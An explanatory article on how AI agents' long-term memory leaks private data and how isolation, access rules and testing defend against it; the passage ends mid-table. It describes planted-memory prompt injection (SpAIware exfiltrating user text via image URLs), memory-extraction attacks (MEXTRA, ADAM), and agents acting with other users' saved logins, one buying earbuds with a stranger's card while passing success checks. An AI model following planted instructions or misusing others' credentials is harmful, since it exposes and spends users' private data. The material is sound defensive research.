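# Preventing AI agents from leaking what they remember: isolation, access control, shorter retention and continuous adversarial testing

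## What does an AI agent remember, and how can that memory leak?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database or send a message, whereas a plain chatbot only writes replies. Many agents also keep information about their users from one session to the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all do this, according to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory. The stored information saves users from repeating themselves, but it can also reach people and services they never meant to share it with. The main defences are to separate users' memories from one another, restrict who may see each memory and what the agent may store or send, keep data for less time, delete it thoroughly, and test the system with continual attacks to find remaining leaks.

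The model retains nothing between steps. At each step, the surrounding software assembles a text, called the context, from instructions, the conversation so far, tool results and any stored memories that seem relevant. The model reads the context and produces an answer or a tool call. Long-term memory is information the software saves outside the model so that it remains available after the session ends. It may be a short list of notes, a user profile or a searchable archive of whole conversations. When ChatGPT gained its memory feature, the model could write notes itself using a tool named "bio". Security researcher Johann Rehberger found the tool in ChatGPT's system prompt and described it in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*.

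*Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), includes task lists, permissions, login credentials and open commitments in what an agent remembers, along with notes about the user. It also explains why persistence changes the safety problem. If an agent forgets everything after each task, a designer can check the current input and tool calls and be reasonably satisfied. If the agent keeps records, a session that looks harmless may draw on confidential or malicious material stored months earlier.

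### The life of one remembered fact

Suppose an AI office assistant serves a finance team of twelve. It reads their email, manages their calendars and calls outside tools, including a travel-booking service. Ruth, a team member, tells it that she has dialysis on Tuesday and Thursday mornings from March, and asks it to keep those hours free.

The model, or a separate program that reads the conversation afterwards, selects this as worth keeping and writes a note. The note could also have come from a clinic email, without Ruth saying anything. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways information enters the store: an explicit request, an automatic summary of a dialogue, something the agent observes while working, and a memory that another agent shares. The calendar only needs to show that Ruth is busy on two mornings a week. An assistant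 that stored less would have left out the word "dialysis", which adds nothing to the task.

The software then files the note, ideally labeled with its owner, source and date. To make the note searchable, it usually also computes a second form of the fact called an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Later a maintenance job condenses old notes to save space. Ruth's entry might become "kidney condition, prefers afternoon meetings", and a summary of the whole team's availability might mention her treatment too. Condensing notes removes detail and can also change what remains. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which the wording of stored notes was sometimes more confident than the user's. Another difficulty is that a team summary mixes facts about several people and has no obvious single owner.

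To retrieve memories relevant to a question, the software computes an embedding *q* for the question and compares it with the embedding *m* of each memory. A common measure is cosine similarity, *q·m* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖), which is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The software then adds the few highest-scoring memories to the context. A question about absences scores high against Ruth's note whether it comes from Ruth, her manager or a new temp, because the formula doesn't take into account who is asking. Any permission check therefore has to be separate from this scoring.

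Once the note is in the context, the model can use it in an answer, an email or a request to a tool. The software deletes the note when Ruth asks the assistant to forget it or when the retention window (the time an item stays before it expires) runs out. It also deletes the embedding and the two summaries only if someone built it to do so.

Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. They treat sharing as a separate phase because a memory can pass from one agent to another, or from one employee's notes into the organisation's. They point out that an attack can begin in one phase and take effect weeks later in another, so a filter that checks only a single exchange never covers both.

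### Five leak routes

Ruth's diagnosis can escape in five ways, and each calls for a different main defence.

| Leak route | In the office | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Another user retrieves the fact | Owen asks who has been away a lot, and the search returns Ruth's note | Memory isolation, which keeps each user's memories out of every other user's retrieval results |
| The right user's fact appears before the wrong audience | Ruth asks for her schedule in a group chat, and the reply mentions dialysis | Access rules that compare the people present now with those present when the agent recorded the fact |
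| A tool or other channel receives it | While booking Ruth's train, the assistant adds her condition to the request | Limits on what the agent stores and on what it may send to each tool |
| A planted instruction sends it out later | A stranger's email leaves an instruction in memory, and the assistant later forwards Ruth's messages | Information-flow control, which labels data by origin or sensitivity and blocks actions that the labels forbid |
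| It survives deletion | Ruth deletes the note, but the team summary still mentions her treatment | Deletion that also reaches derived copies, such as summaries, embeddings and cache entries |

Shorter retention reduces what can leak through any of these routes, and adversarial testing helps check whether the other defences work.

Some of these leaks happen without an attacker. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the example of an agent that serves a research group. It learns one scientist's crystallography methods and writes them into a shared "playbook". When a colleague asks in good faith what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals an unpublished research direction. The example also shows a drawback of isolation, which would take away the shared playbook the group wanted.

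An ownership check would not stop the leak in the group chat, because the memory belongs to Ruth and Ruth asked the question. The problem is that nine other people were reading. Isolation also does little to prevent the leak in the train booking, where the assistant is again working for Ruth with her own memories but leaks them in the request it writes. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) builds an attack that uses this tool route against agents that already keep users' memories apart.

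In prompt injection, an agent reads some text, such as an email or a web page, and wrongly treats it as an instruction. A planted instruction is a delayed form of this attack that can stay in memory through many ordinary sessions before the agent acts on it. Das and colleagues name three preconditions: a persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that can transmit data. The office assistant meets all three, as does almost any assistant that handles email.

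Researchers have probably paid too little attention to information that survives deletion. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on persistent agents and found that the literature focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it.

### How this differs from memorised training data

Language models can also leak text from their training data, which is an older and better-known problem than leaks from a memory store. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to fit a very large body of text, and the model sometimes becomes able to reproduce passages from that text. If Ruth's diagnosis had appeared on a public web page before training, a model might repeat it even without a memory store.

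Leaks from a memory store and leaks from a model's weights have different remedies. A memory store holds separate records, so software can give each one an owner and an expiry date, check permission before the record reaches the model, and delete it. Weights contain no separate record of Ruth that software could attach a permission to, and removing a single fact from them is a research problem. In other respects the store is more exposed, because its contents are recent and private, and retrieval puts the exact wording in the model's context, so the model only has to copy it.

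Stored memory and trained weights are not always clearly separate. Lin and colleagues discuss experimental systems that hold memory as a matrix of numbers, updated with each new experience while the trained weights stay fixed. Correcting one fact in that matrix requires working out which updates produced it. If a company trains a later model on stored conversations, a fact from them can end up in that model's weights, and deleting the original note won't remove it from there.

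### Early warnings and the SpAIware demonstration

In 1988 Norm Hardy described the underlying security problem as the "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own legitimate authority. Das and colleagues credit Kai Greshake and co-authors with applying the idea to language models in 2023, in work on instructions hidden in the external content that an application processes. At that stage the danger mostly ended with the conversation, but with long-term memory it can continue into later ones.

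In 2024, Rehberger demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's macOS application that he called SpAIware. He later wrote it up with Manuel Herrador in the journal *Future Generation Computer Systems* (2026). His original account on Embrace The Red, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, describes how the attack works. A user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted document or website, and text in it causes ChatGPT to save an instruction to long-term memory. That instruction loads into every later conversation and makes ChatGPT add an invisible image to its replies, with what the user has typed included in the image's web address. When the application fetches the image, it sends that address, including the user's words, to the attacker's server.

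Rehberger reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran in the user's application, and only the web version had it. The macOS and Android apps then shipped without it. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the ticket, calling it a model safety issue rather than a security concern. He sent the complete demonstration in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

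That fix closed the image channel but, as Embrace The Red reported at the time, did not stop a website or document from writing to memory. An instruction planted before the update could therefore have stayed in memory and sent data out through any other channel that became available. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of attacks on agents, identifies the assumption that SpAIware broke, namely that a new session starts free of untrusted content the model read in the last one. It also mentions a different fix, refusing memory writes once the agent has read untrusted material. In 2025 Rehberger found the same weakness in the coding tool Windsurf. According to Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, an injected instruction could call the product's memory-writing tool without a person's approval.

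### Measuring a leak

SpAIware showed that a leak was possible, but it did not show how much of a memory store an attacker could extract. Researchers measure that with two figures that are easy to confuse.

The extraction rate is the number of distinct records the attacker recovers divided by the number in the store. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal, so it depends on how that goal is defined. Das and colleagues, who attack a simulated email assistant, count a success only when the message that reaches the attacker contains all the personal details the user had typed. Another team may use a much looser criterion. One rate can also be low while the other is high. If one attempt in ten works but recovers every record in the store, the attack success rate is 10% and the extraction rate is 100%.

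Testers often measure leaks with canaries, which are unique made-up secrets placed in the agent's memory, such as a false locker code for Ruth. If the code turns up in Owen's answers or in a request to the booking service, it must have come from that memory. A remark that Ruth is often away on Tuesdays would be weaker evidence, because it could have come from a shared calendar. A search for the exact code will miss a reply that paraphrases a memory, so a test that recovers no canaries has not ruled out every leak.

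### MEXTRA and ADAM

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first systematic measurements of these leaks, using an attack called MEXTRA. The researchers tested two research agents. EHRAgent answers questions about electronic health records by writing and running code, and RAP shops on a simulated website. Both save users' requests with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as worked examples for new requests. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only send requests and read the output.

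A MEXTRA request must ask for the earlier examples in the agent's context and specify a form that the agent's normal workflow will deliver. The form matters because one agent returns the output of a program and the other acts on a web page. The researchers also generated varied requests automatically, some for an attacker who knows only the agent's general purpose and some for one who knows how the agent scores similarity.

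With 30 requests against a store of 200 records, MEXTRA extracted 50 records (25%) from EHRAgent and 26 (13%) from RAP. EHRAgent retrieves four records per request, so 30 requests could have retrieved 120 different records. They retrieved only 55, because many requests pulled up the same ones, and the attacker obtained 50 of those 55. Reaching new records was therefore harder than getting the model to copy out the ones in its context. The agents also leaked more when they retrieved more records per request and when they compared texts letter by letter rather than by meaning.

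Neither agent checked who owned a record before retrieving it, so the figures are a baseline for a shared store with no isolation, not an estimate for commercial assistants.

The attack in *ADAM*, published in 2026, estimates how the contents of the victim's memory are distributed and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query. Roughly, this directs queries toward the parts of the memory it is least certain about, so it wastes fewer on records it already has. *ADAM* reports attack success rates of up to 100%, well above those of earlier methods.

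That number alone doesn't mean the attacker obtained the whole store, because an attack success rate measures the share of attempts that succeed, not how many records each one recovers. Suppose a test counts an attempt as successful if it recovers at least one new record. Thirty attempts that each recover one new record from a store of 200 would score 100% on attack success and 15% on extraction. That would still be bad for the defender, because if the success rate held, each further attempt would expose at least one more record until the attacker ran out of attempts or the store ran out of records.

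## How well does separating users' memories stop one user from reading another's?

MEXTRA extracted a quarter of EHRAgent's records from a store in which nothing checked whose records they were. Memory isolation adds that check. Lin and colleagues write the requirement as a formula. When user *π* sends a query *q* to a memory store *M*, the retrieval results *R* must satisfy

*R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ { *m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ scope(*m*) }

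where scope(*m*) is the set of people currently allowed to see memory *m*. In words, the search may return only what this user is allowed to see, whatever the question was. For a private note, scope(*m*) contains just the owner.

Databases have kept customers' records apart for decades, so separating users' memories is not hard in principle, but enforcing the separation on every route to the data is harder.

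### Four places to check ownership

Suppose the finance team's assistant keeps everyone's notes in one pool, and Owen asks it who has been away a lot this spring. The software scores every note against his question and puts the three best in the context. With invented scores, the top of the list might look like this:

| Note | Owner | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis on Tuesday and Thursday mornings from March | Ruth | 0.81 |
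| Off sick for two weeks in February | Priya | 0.77 |
| On leave 6–10 April | Owen | 0.74 |
| Wants to use up his leave before the end of June | Owen | 0.63 |
| Covers the phones when colleagues are out | Owen | 0.58 |

Ruth's diagnosis and Priya's sick leave both rank in the top three. Whether Owen learns of them now depends on how the model words its answer.

If each user has a separate store, the software opens only Owen's and the search returns his three notes. A bug in the search can't expose Ruth's note, because her note isn't in his store. The remaining danger is that the software opens the wrong store.

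A namespace is a named partition inside a shared database. The software sends the name of Owen's partition with the query, the database searches only that partition, and Owen gets the same three notes. The protection depends on the software supplying the right name.

With an ownership filter, all the notes stay in one index and each query must include an extra condition, owner = Owen. If the database applies the condition while it searches, Owen again gets his three notes. But if a developer adds a feature and forgets the condition, the search covers everyone's notes again, and no error message appears. Some databases offer row-level security, which adds the condition to every query automatically. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends either row-level security or namespaces, so that the database enforces the rule instead of the application's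 code.

The last place to check who owns a note is after the search. The software searches the whole pool, picks the same top three notes as before and drops the two that aren't Owen's. Ruth's diagnosis never reaches the model, but Owen gets one note instead of three because his colleagues' notes took up the other places. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried such a filter on a pool of login details from 99 simulated users, and it left the agent with no memories in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. Fetching more candidates before filtering would help, but it would slow the search. Checking the results makes more sense as a backstop, where it catches a missing filter or a wrong namespace and seldom has anything to remove.

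### What the vendors describe

*Isolated but Exposed*, which presents an attack that bypasses isolation through the agent's tools, also summarises the documentation of three products. According to the summary, OpenAI ties each ChatGPT memory to one user's account, where no other account can reach it, and Anthropic does the same for Claude. ChatGPT's company workspaces add a boundary around the organisation.

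Mem0, a memory service that developers build into their agents, keeps all users' memories in the same physical database and separates them with filters on labels for the user, agent, session and application. This is the ownership filter from the example above, and it works as long as the developer's code passes the right user label. Mem0's *Preventing Context Leaks When Multiple Agents Share a User Thread*, a promotional guide, says that agents "only access memory authorized for their specific thread or user".

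These descriptions cover how the products should behave, so they can't reveal a bug. ChatGPT and Claude also separate memories by account, so a couple who use the same login share the same memories.

### Evidence that the checks work, and what they cost

Mudgal and co-authors tested isolation with synthetic users in a paper called MemLeak (October 2026). As Lin and colleagues describe it, the leaks between users came from pooled retrieval that returned another user's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner and checking ownership on the returned context could each block that path. This is what one would expect, but it is useful to know that the fault was in retrieval, because a developer can fix retrieval without retraining a model. (Another paper with the same name, *MemLeak* (2026), studies a different problem: whether an agent can still recover a fact from a user's saved images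 after that user has retracted it.)

Tuning the search cannot replace an ownership check. In a study by So and colleagues, a pooled store held 763 past logins from AppWorld, a simulated world of apps such as Gmail, Amazon and Venmo. In the main set-up, the top five notes returned for a task included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Across 54 combinations of note wording, query, search method and number of notes returned, that figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only splitting the store by user brought it to zero.

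Giving each user a separate store is easy for a finance team of twelve, but it becomes an engineering problem for a large consumer app. *RedMem-Store* (2026) examines the 400 million user memories of RedNote, a Chinese social media app. It finds that ordinary vector databases, which are built to search embeddings, don't scale to that many memories, whether users have separate indexes or share one. Each separate index carries a fixed overhead, even for a user with ten notes, while a search of a shared index has to exclude everyone else's records. RedNote now runs a purpose-built engine in which each user takes up resources in proportion to what they store. Its search function requires the user as an input and ranks only that user's memories, so developers are less likely to forget to filter by user.

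### A lookup that skipped the check

Software can find a record by searching or fetch it directly by its ID number, for example when a user clicks on a note in a list. A search filter doesn't restrict direct fetches. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, and found a gap of this kind.

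MemClaw separates memories by tenant (a customer organisation), fleet (a group of AI agents within a tenant) and individual agent. The researchers set up four fleets of six agents within one tenant. One agent in each fleet saved two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone, each containing a canary. All 24 agents then tried to reach all eight secrets. Of these 192 attempts, the rules allowed 28 and forbade 164.

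Search returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden attempts (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 allowed ones. Margalit and colleagues conclude that search applied the fleet restriction only partially. Another of their experiments, which used ordinary facts instead of secrets, would not have exposed this flaw on its own, because agents from other fleets made 80 searches and found nothing they shouldn't have.

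The direct lookup had a simpler fault. MemClaw gives each agent a trust level, and an agent needs level 2 to read another fleet's records. But a level 1 agent asked for another fleet's record by its ID and got it. The gateway, which handles incoming requests, had identified the agent correctly and replaced any identity the caller supplied with the verified one. However, the code that fetched the record checked only the tenant and ignored the agent, the fleet and the trust level.

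The researchers reported the gap, and the service had a fix in place the next day. In a repeat test, level 1 agents obtained 0 of 36 records from other fleets. Level 2 agents still obtained all 36 of theirs, so the fix hadn't blocked everyone. By the interval method the researchers use for their other rates, zero leaks in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The small sample matters less here than it would in a test of a model's behaviour, since a check written in code normally gives the same answer every time. A more serious doubt is whether some other route, such as an export or a bulk edit, also lacks the check. Because every test ran inside a single tenant, the results apply to teams within one customer and are weak evidence about separation between customers.

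Web developers call this kind of mistake an insecure direct object reference. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, documents another case, in the screen where people review an agent's memories. An operator of agent A who guessed or collected the IDs of agent B's memories could have approved, rejected, deleted or merged them. The corrected code changes a memory only if both its ID and its agent match. It also gives the same error message for any mismatch, so an intruder can't tell from it which condition failed. But all operators still share one access key, so the screen can't keep one operator away from another's agents.

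A bad default setting can have the same effect as a missing check. OSV's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, concerns Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. Spring AI's chat memory supplied a default conversation ID, and if the developer didn't replace it, one user's data could reach another. The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity.

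Caches are easy to overlook because they sit outside the memory store. To save money, some applications keep past answers and reuse them when a new question is similar enough. If Ruth asks about her schedule and Owen then asks almost the same thing, he may get the answer the assistant wrote for her. tianpan.co recommends including the customer's identity in the label for every cached item. Ruth and Owen are on the same finance team and belong to the same customer, so their labels would also need to include the user's identity.

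A subtler leak comes from the servers that run the model, which often save the intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, describes research in which one user tested guesses about another's prompt by checking whether the server had reused its saved calculations. An ownership check on the memory store would not detect this, because no record is passed between users.

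### When colleagues share memory on purpose

Some teams want to share memory, as the research group did with its playbook, and strict isolation rules that out. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people share an agent's memory in good faith. In its main example, a user asks for the number of patients last year and explains that she means the past 12 months, which the agent saves. Somebody else later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number because the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so.

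The researchers wrote 34 conventions like this one, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. Some fixed the meaning of a term, while others set a rule for processing data, such as rounding costs, or a way of working, such as counting each patient only once. The researchers paired each convention with up to three related tasks from a later user, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the earlier conversation. They ran every pair three times and counted how often the earlier conversation changed the later result.

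Both agents in the study ran on GPT-4o. EHRAgent worked with two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. MURMUR worked in a simulated Slack workspace and could see every user's past conversation. In the table, the first figure is the share of results that changed with ordinary shared memory. The second is the share that changed after Yang and colleagues added a cleaning step, in which a language model rewrote each interaction before the agent saved it. The rewriting was meant to keep the reusable facts and remove personal preferences and local definitions. If the model couldn't separate them, the agent saved nothing.

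| Type of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a term | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Rule for processing data | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Way of working | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All types | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning worked well in Slack, where the shared memory is just conversation, because deleting the text of a convention left the agent nothing to follow. EHRAgent also saves the program code that answered each question, and cleaning left traces of the convention in that code. It could delete a sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding command, and the agent would then copy the code for the next user. This happened more with MIMIC-III, whose complicated database made the agent rely more on old code. Ways of working were the hardest to remove because they shape a whole program and aren't contained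 in any single line.

With eICU, almost all the failures were confident wrong answers rather than visible errors, so a user would have had no reason to suspect that a colleague's habits had affected the result.

The overall rates, 57% to 71%, are now quoted as a privacy statistic. Hughes, in *57-71% of AI agents leak data between users. Here's what to do*, attributes the range to a June 2026 survey by Mem0 of eight agent products and presents it as the share that leak memory between users. The range almost certainly comes from Yang and colleagues, who published the same result in April. They measured the share of task runs, not products, in which the result changed. They tested two research agents, on tasks they had picked because an earlier convention might affect them. The rates also don't measure disclosure, since a user who receives a wrongly rounded cost has learned nothing private about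 anyone.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) present a privacy benchmark for assistants that serve several people in an organisation. They point out that information can reach the wrong colleague through shared memory, messages between agents, or users' exchanges with the agents. Isolating users' memories directly addresses only the first.

Some shared records have no single owner to check. If the assistant saves an average salary that it calculated for the payroll department, the number alone doesn't show which data went into it. *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) simulates departments that reuse each other's saved results. A system that judged a result by its content alone leaked restricted data at a rate of 18.8% with a small invented database and 25.5% with a larger standard one. A system that traced which columns each result came from, and refused results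 from restricted columns, leaked nothing. The rule built into the simulation guarantees zero leaks, so the test shows what correct tracing would achieve but not how often a real system would trace correctly. Even with correct tracing, someone has to decide which colleagues may see which results, and ownership rules aren't detailed enough for that.

### Acting with someone else's login

An agent can do harm with another person's memory even if nobody reads it. If the store contains Ruth's airline password, the assistant might use it while booking a trip for Owen and change her flight. So and colleagues divide this into three events. Another user's credential reaches the context (*E*, for exposure), the agent acts with it (*B*, for behaviour), and the other user's account changes (*S*, for state). In AppWorld each event requires the one before it, so the probability of harm is a product:

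Pr[*S*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*B* | *E*] × Pr[*S* | *B*]

Splitting the memory store by user makes the first factor zero, so the whole product is zero. If users still share one store, the other factors determine how much harm follows.

In ordinary use of the pooled store, the second factor was small. The model DeepSeek Flash acted with another user's login in 0 of 60 tasks when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. The researchers tested further partly because an agent may not find the user's own login in memory. In a deliberately risky case, they replaced the user's login for one app with another person's valid login and presented it as the user's record.

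All seven models tested used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs. DeepSeek did so in 31 of 35 runs, and in 10 of those the other person's account changed. That is about 29% of all its runs, compared with 43% for Claude Sonnet 5. Across three of the models, 29 runs passed the benchmark's own success checks even though the agent had used someone else's login. In one of them, the agent bought a pair of earbuds with the other person's saved card.

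Naming the owner in the note prevented almost all of this. When notes differed only in whether they included the owner's name, as in "Earlier session for" followed by the name, including it cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The form of the label also mattered. A tag at the end of the line stopped the misuse completely for Grok 4.7 but barely helped Sonnet, which still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs, down from 31. A general instruction to use only the requester's own credentials also did little for Sonnet (31 to 25) and more for DeepSeek (31 to 13). But when memory held only the user's own logins, naming the owner led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks.

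A wrong owner label is about as bad as no label. When every line named the current user as the owner, and the owner's name came first in the line, DeepSeek and Sonnet used the other person's login in 32 and 30 of 35 runs, respectively. Working out the owner afterwards is also unreliable. A language model with a list of all the users identified the owner of 69% of unlabelled notes, but of none where the username was a phone number. Because the user is already logged in when a note is saved, So and colleagues recommend recording the owner then, from the authenticated session, in addition to splitting the store by user.

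## How should access rules decide which memories enter a conversation?

An owner label records who a note belongs to, but not who else may see it. Ruth talks to the assistant alone, with one colleague and in group chats, and her dialysis note carries the same label in all three settings, so an ownership check can't stop the leak in the group chat. The check can also be too strict. If Ruth announces in the group chat that the budget meeting has moved to Friday, a filter that files the announcement under her name will later keep it from a colleague who was there.

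Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains both mistakes. On her view, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it, so no fact is private or public in itself. To judge a flow, one has to know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence. In an example from Gupta and colleagues that is close to Ruth's, it may be fine for an assistant to tell the HR department about an employee's medical appointment, but it shouldn't mention the appointment to a colleague who only asks whether she is free for a meeting.

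Software can establish who is in a chat more easily than it can establish a team's norms, because messaging services keep lists of members but few teams have written down their norms. Some designs therefore apply a fixed rule about recipients, while others have a language model judge the whole situation.

### A rule based on who was present

Sibo Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a fixed rule for a personal agent that serves one owner and also talks to other people on the owner's behalf. When the agent saves a memory *F*, it also saves the memory's audience, Aud(*F*), which is the set of people present at the time. Before each later turn in a conversation *C*, it looks up the current viewers, *V*(*C*). The memory may enter the context only if

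*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*F*)

In words, everyone present now must already belong to the memory's audience. A public memory has everyone as its audience, so it always passes.

Suppose Ruth owns such an agent, and it also talks to Alice and Bob for her. It has saved the following memories:

| Memory | Audience | Ruth alone | Ruth and Alice | Ruth and Bob | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth has dialysis on Tuesdays and Thursdays | Ruth | Yes | No | No | No |
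| Alice is looking for another job | Ruth, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The budget meeting has moved to Friday | Ruth, Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth is up for promotion (told to Alice on Monday) | Ruth, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth is up for promotion (told to Bob on Tuesday) | Ruth, Bob | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Bob can ask about the budget meeting in a private chat because he was in the group when Ruth announced it. A system that kept a separate memory for each conversation couldn't use her announcement there. Bob can't learn about Alice's job search, however he phrases the question. In general, adding a person to a conversation can reduce the set of memories that may enter it, but never expand it.

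Alice and Bob both know about the promotion, but the agent holds two records of it. Neither record has an audience that includes all three people, so the rule withholds both when they meet as a group. Liu deliberately accepts this overblocking. To avoid it, the agent would have to infer from the content that the two records describe the same fact, and a mistake could cause a leak. Alice might also not know that Bob knows.

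If the agent can't tell who is present, it admits only public memories. It also doesn't save a memory if it can't tell who was present.

The access check runs before the model reads anything. Liu argues that filtering the model's answer would be too late, because the private fact would already be in the context. Such a filter could also miss the exposure, since a model may give an acceptable answer even when its context contains a forbidden fact.

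A practical drawback is that the rule can only admit or withhold a whole memory. In the group chat, it would withhold Ruth's entire dialysis note, including the times. The agent might then wrongly tell her colleagues that she is free on Tuesday morning, unless it had saved her busy times in a separate memory open to a wider audience.

### Zero forbidden memories in 79 scenarios

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios. In some, people pried for facts from conversations they had not joined, and in others the evidence about who was present was contradictory or someone had planted a memory. No forbidden memory entered the context, and every permitted one remained available. The agent fell back to public memories in all 16 scenarios where it should have.

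The zero follows from the rule. The software compares two sets of people and leaves out any memory that fails the comparison, so clever wording can't change the result. With the rule switched off, a forbidden memory entered the conversation in all 79 scenarios, but only because Liu had built each scenario that way. The test checks whether the code applies the rule correctly, which code can fail to do, as MemClaw's unguarded lookup shows. It doesn't measure resistance to a real attacker, who might forge a sender's identity or get added to a chat. Liu assumes that the messaging service identifies the participants correctly.

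The implementation had to cover three kinds of storage: recent messages, a summarised long-term store and a knowledge graph, which records people, things and the links between them. The graph's summary of a person could mix facts from several audiences without recording which audience each fact came from, so Liu withheld these summaries from everyone except the owner.

In a follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), Liu tested the rule on 10,000 generated histories of conversations among several people. None of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82% of the contexts built by ordinary relevance search. The follow-up isn't independent confirmation, and the absence of leaks again follows from the rule's design.

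The result on usefulness is more informative, because the rule doesn't guarantee it. The share of needed, permitted evidence among the top five results was 0.30 higher with the rule than with unrestricted search. Unrestricted search had filled some of those places with facts about other people, which is also why Owen got one note instead of three.

The follow-up also lets the owner solve the promotion problem. Ruth can issue a grant, which opens one memory to one audience. The software checks each audience separately, so granting Alice's record to Ruth and Bob would not open it to a conversation among all three. Ruth would have to name all three in the grant. One option for a summary that draws on several memories is to limit its audience to people who belong to every source's audience. A team summary that used Ruth's private note would then be visible only to Ruth.

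### Permission graphs and automatic labels

Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system by Alireza Rezazadeh and co-authors, bases access on configured permissions rather than on who was present. It has a private and a shared memory store and represents permissions as a graph. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues write in *AIM* (2026) that the graph links users to the agents they may use. Liu adds that it governs which resources each agent can reach, that the links can change over time and that every stored fragment carries a record of its origin.

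A graph suits an organisation whose staff change roles. If Bob leaves the finance team, an administrator can remove his link to the team's agent. Under the audience rule, he would stay in the budget note's audience until someone narrowed it, because he was in the chat. With a graph, an administrator can also give a new payroll manager access to records made before she arrived, which the audience rule would allow only through grants. However, somebody has to keep the graph correct. Audience labels need less upkeep because the software reads them from the chat's membership.

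AIM, a system built at Microsoft, has a language model label each memory as public or private when the agent saves it. Users may retrieve any public memory and their own private ones. AIM applies this rule inside the search index, like an ownership filter. Only the owner may update or delete a memory, even a public one.

The index enforces access labels strictly, but a model has to guess each label. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 simulated interactions with 93 users, and the models chose the correct label 89.5% to 96.0% of the time on average. Roughly 73% of the memories in the test were private, so a system that marked everything private would have been right that often. Labeling a public fact private is an inconvenience, but labeling a private fact public makes it available to every user, even when the index enforces the labels correctly.

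Two labels also can't limit a memory to the three people in a conversation. AIM would have to keep the news of Ruth's promotion from Alice or show it to the whole company. Johnson and colleagues suggest that later versions could limit public memories to groups of users. Another weakness they name is that any user can add a false public memory.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Fixed rules about recipients don't account for why a memory is being used. Suppose Ruth is alone with her agent and asks it to draft a letter to her landlord. She is the only viewer, so all her memories may enter the context, and the audience rule doesn't keep her dialysis out of the letter. Liu says that the rule covers only the recipient part of contextual integrity. Deciding what a landlord needs to know requires judgement about purpose, and most systems leave that judgement to the model.

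CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Niloofar Mireshghallah and co-authors, tests this judgement. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model receives a synthetic user's profile as its memory and has to help with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord. Each personal fact is labelled as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. Medical history, for example, doesn't belong in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models violated these labels at rates of up to 69%. That is the worst result among 2025 models and shouldn't be taken as typical of current ones.

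PiSAs, the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, tests newer models in an organisational setting. In each of its 265 scenarios, a team's agents must reach a decision, such as who should take on a piece of work. Each fact in a scenario has one label stating whether the decision requires it and another listing the users who may know it, either because they were told or because their role entitles them to it.

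The researchers tested eight models in three designs, using an instruction that strongly emphasized privacy. In the first design, a single agent held everyone's information. In the other two, each user had an agent that held only that user's information. These agents exchanged messages through a coordinator in the second design and directly in the third. The table gives averages over the eight models.

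| Design | Inappropriate facts used | Facts exposed to the wrong user | Required facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
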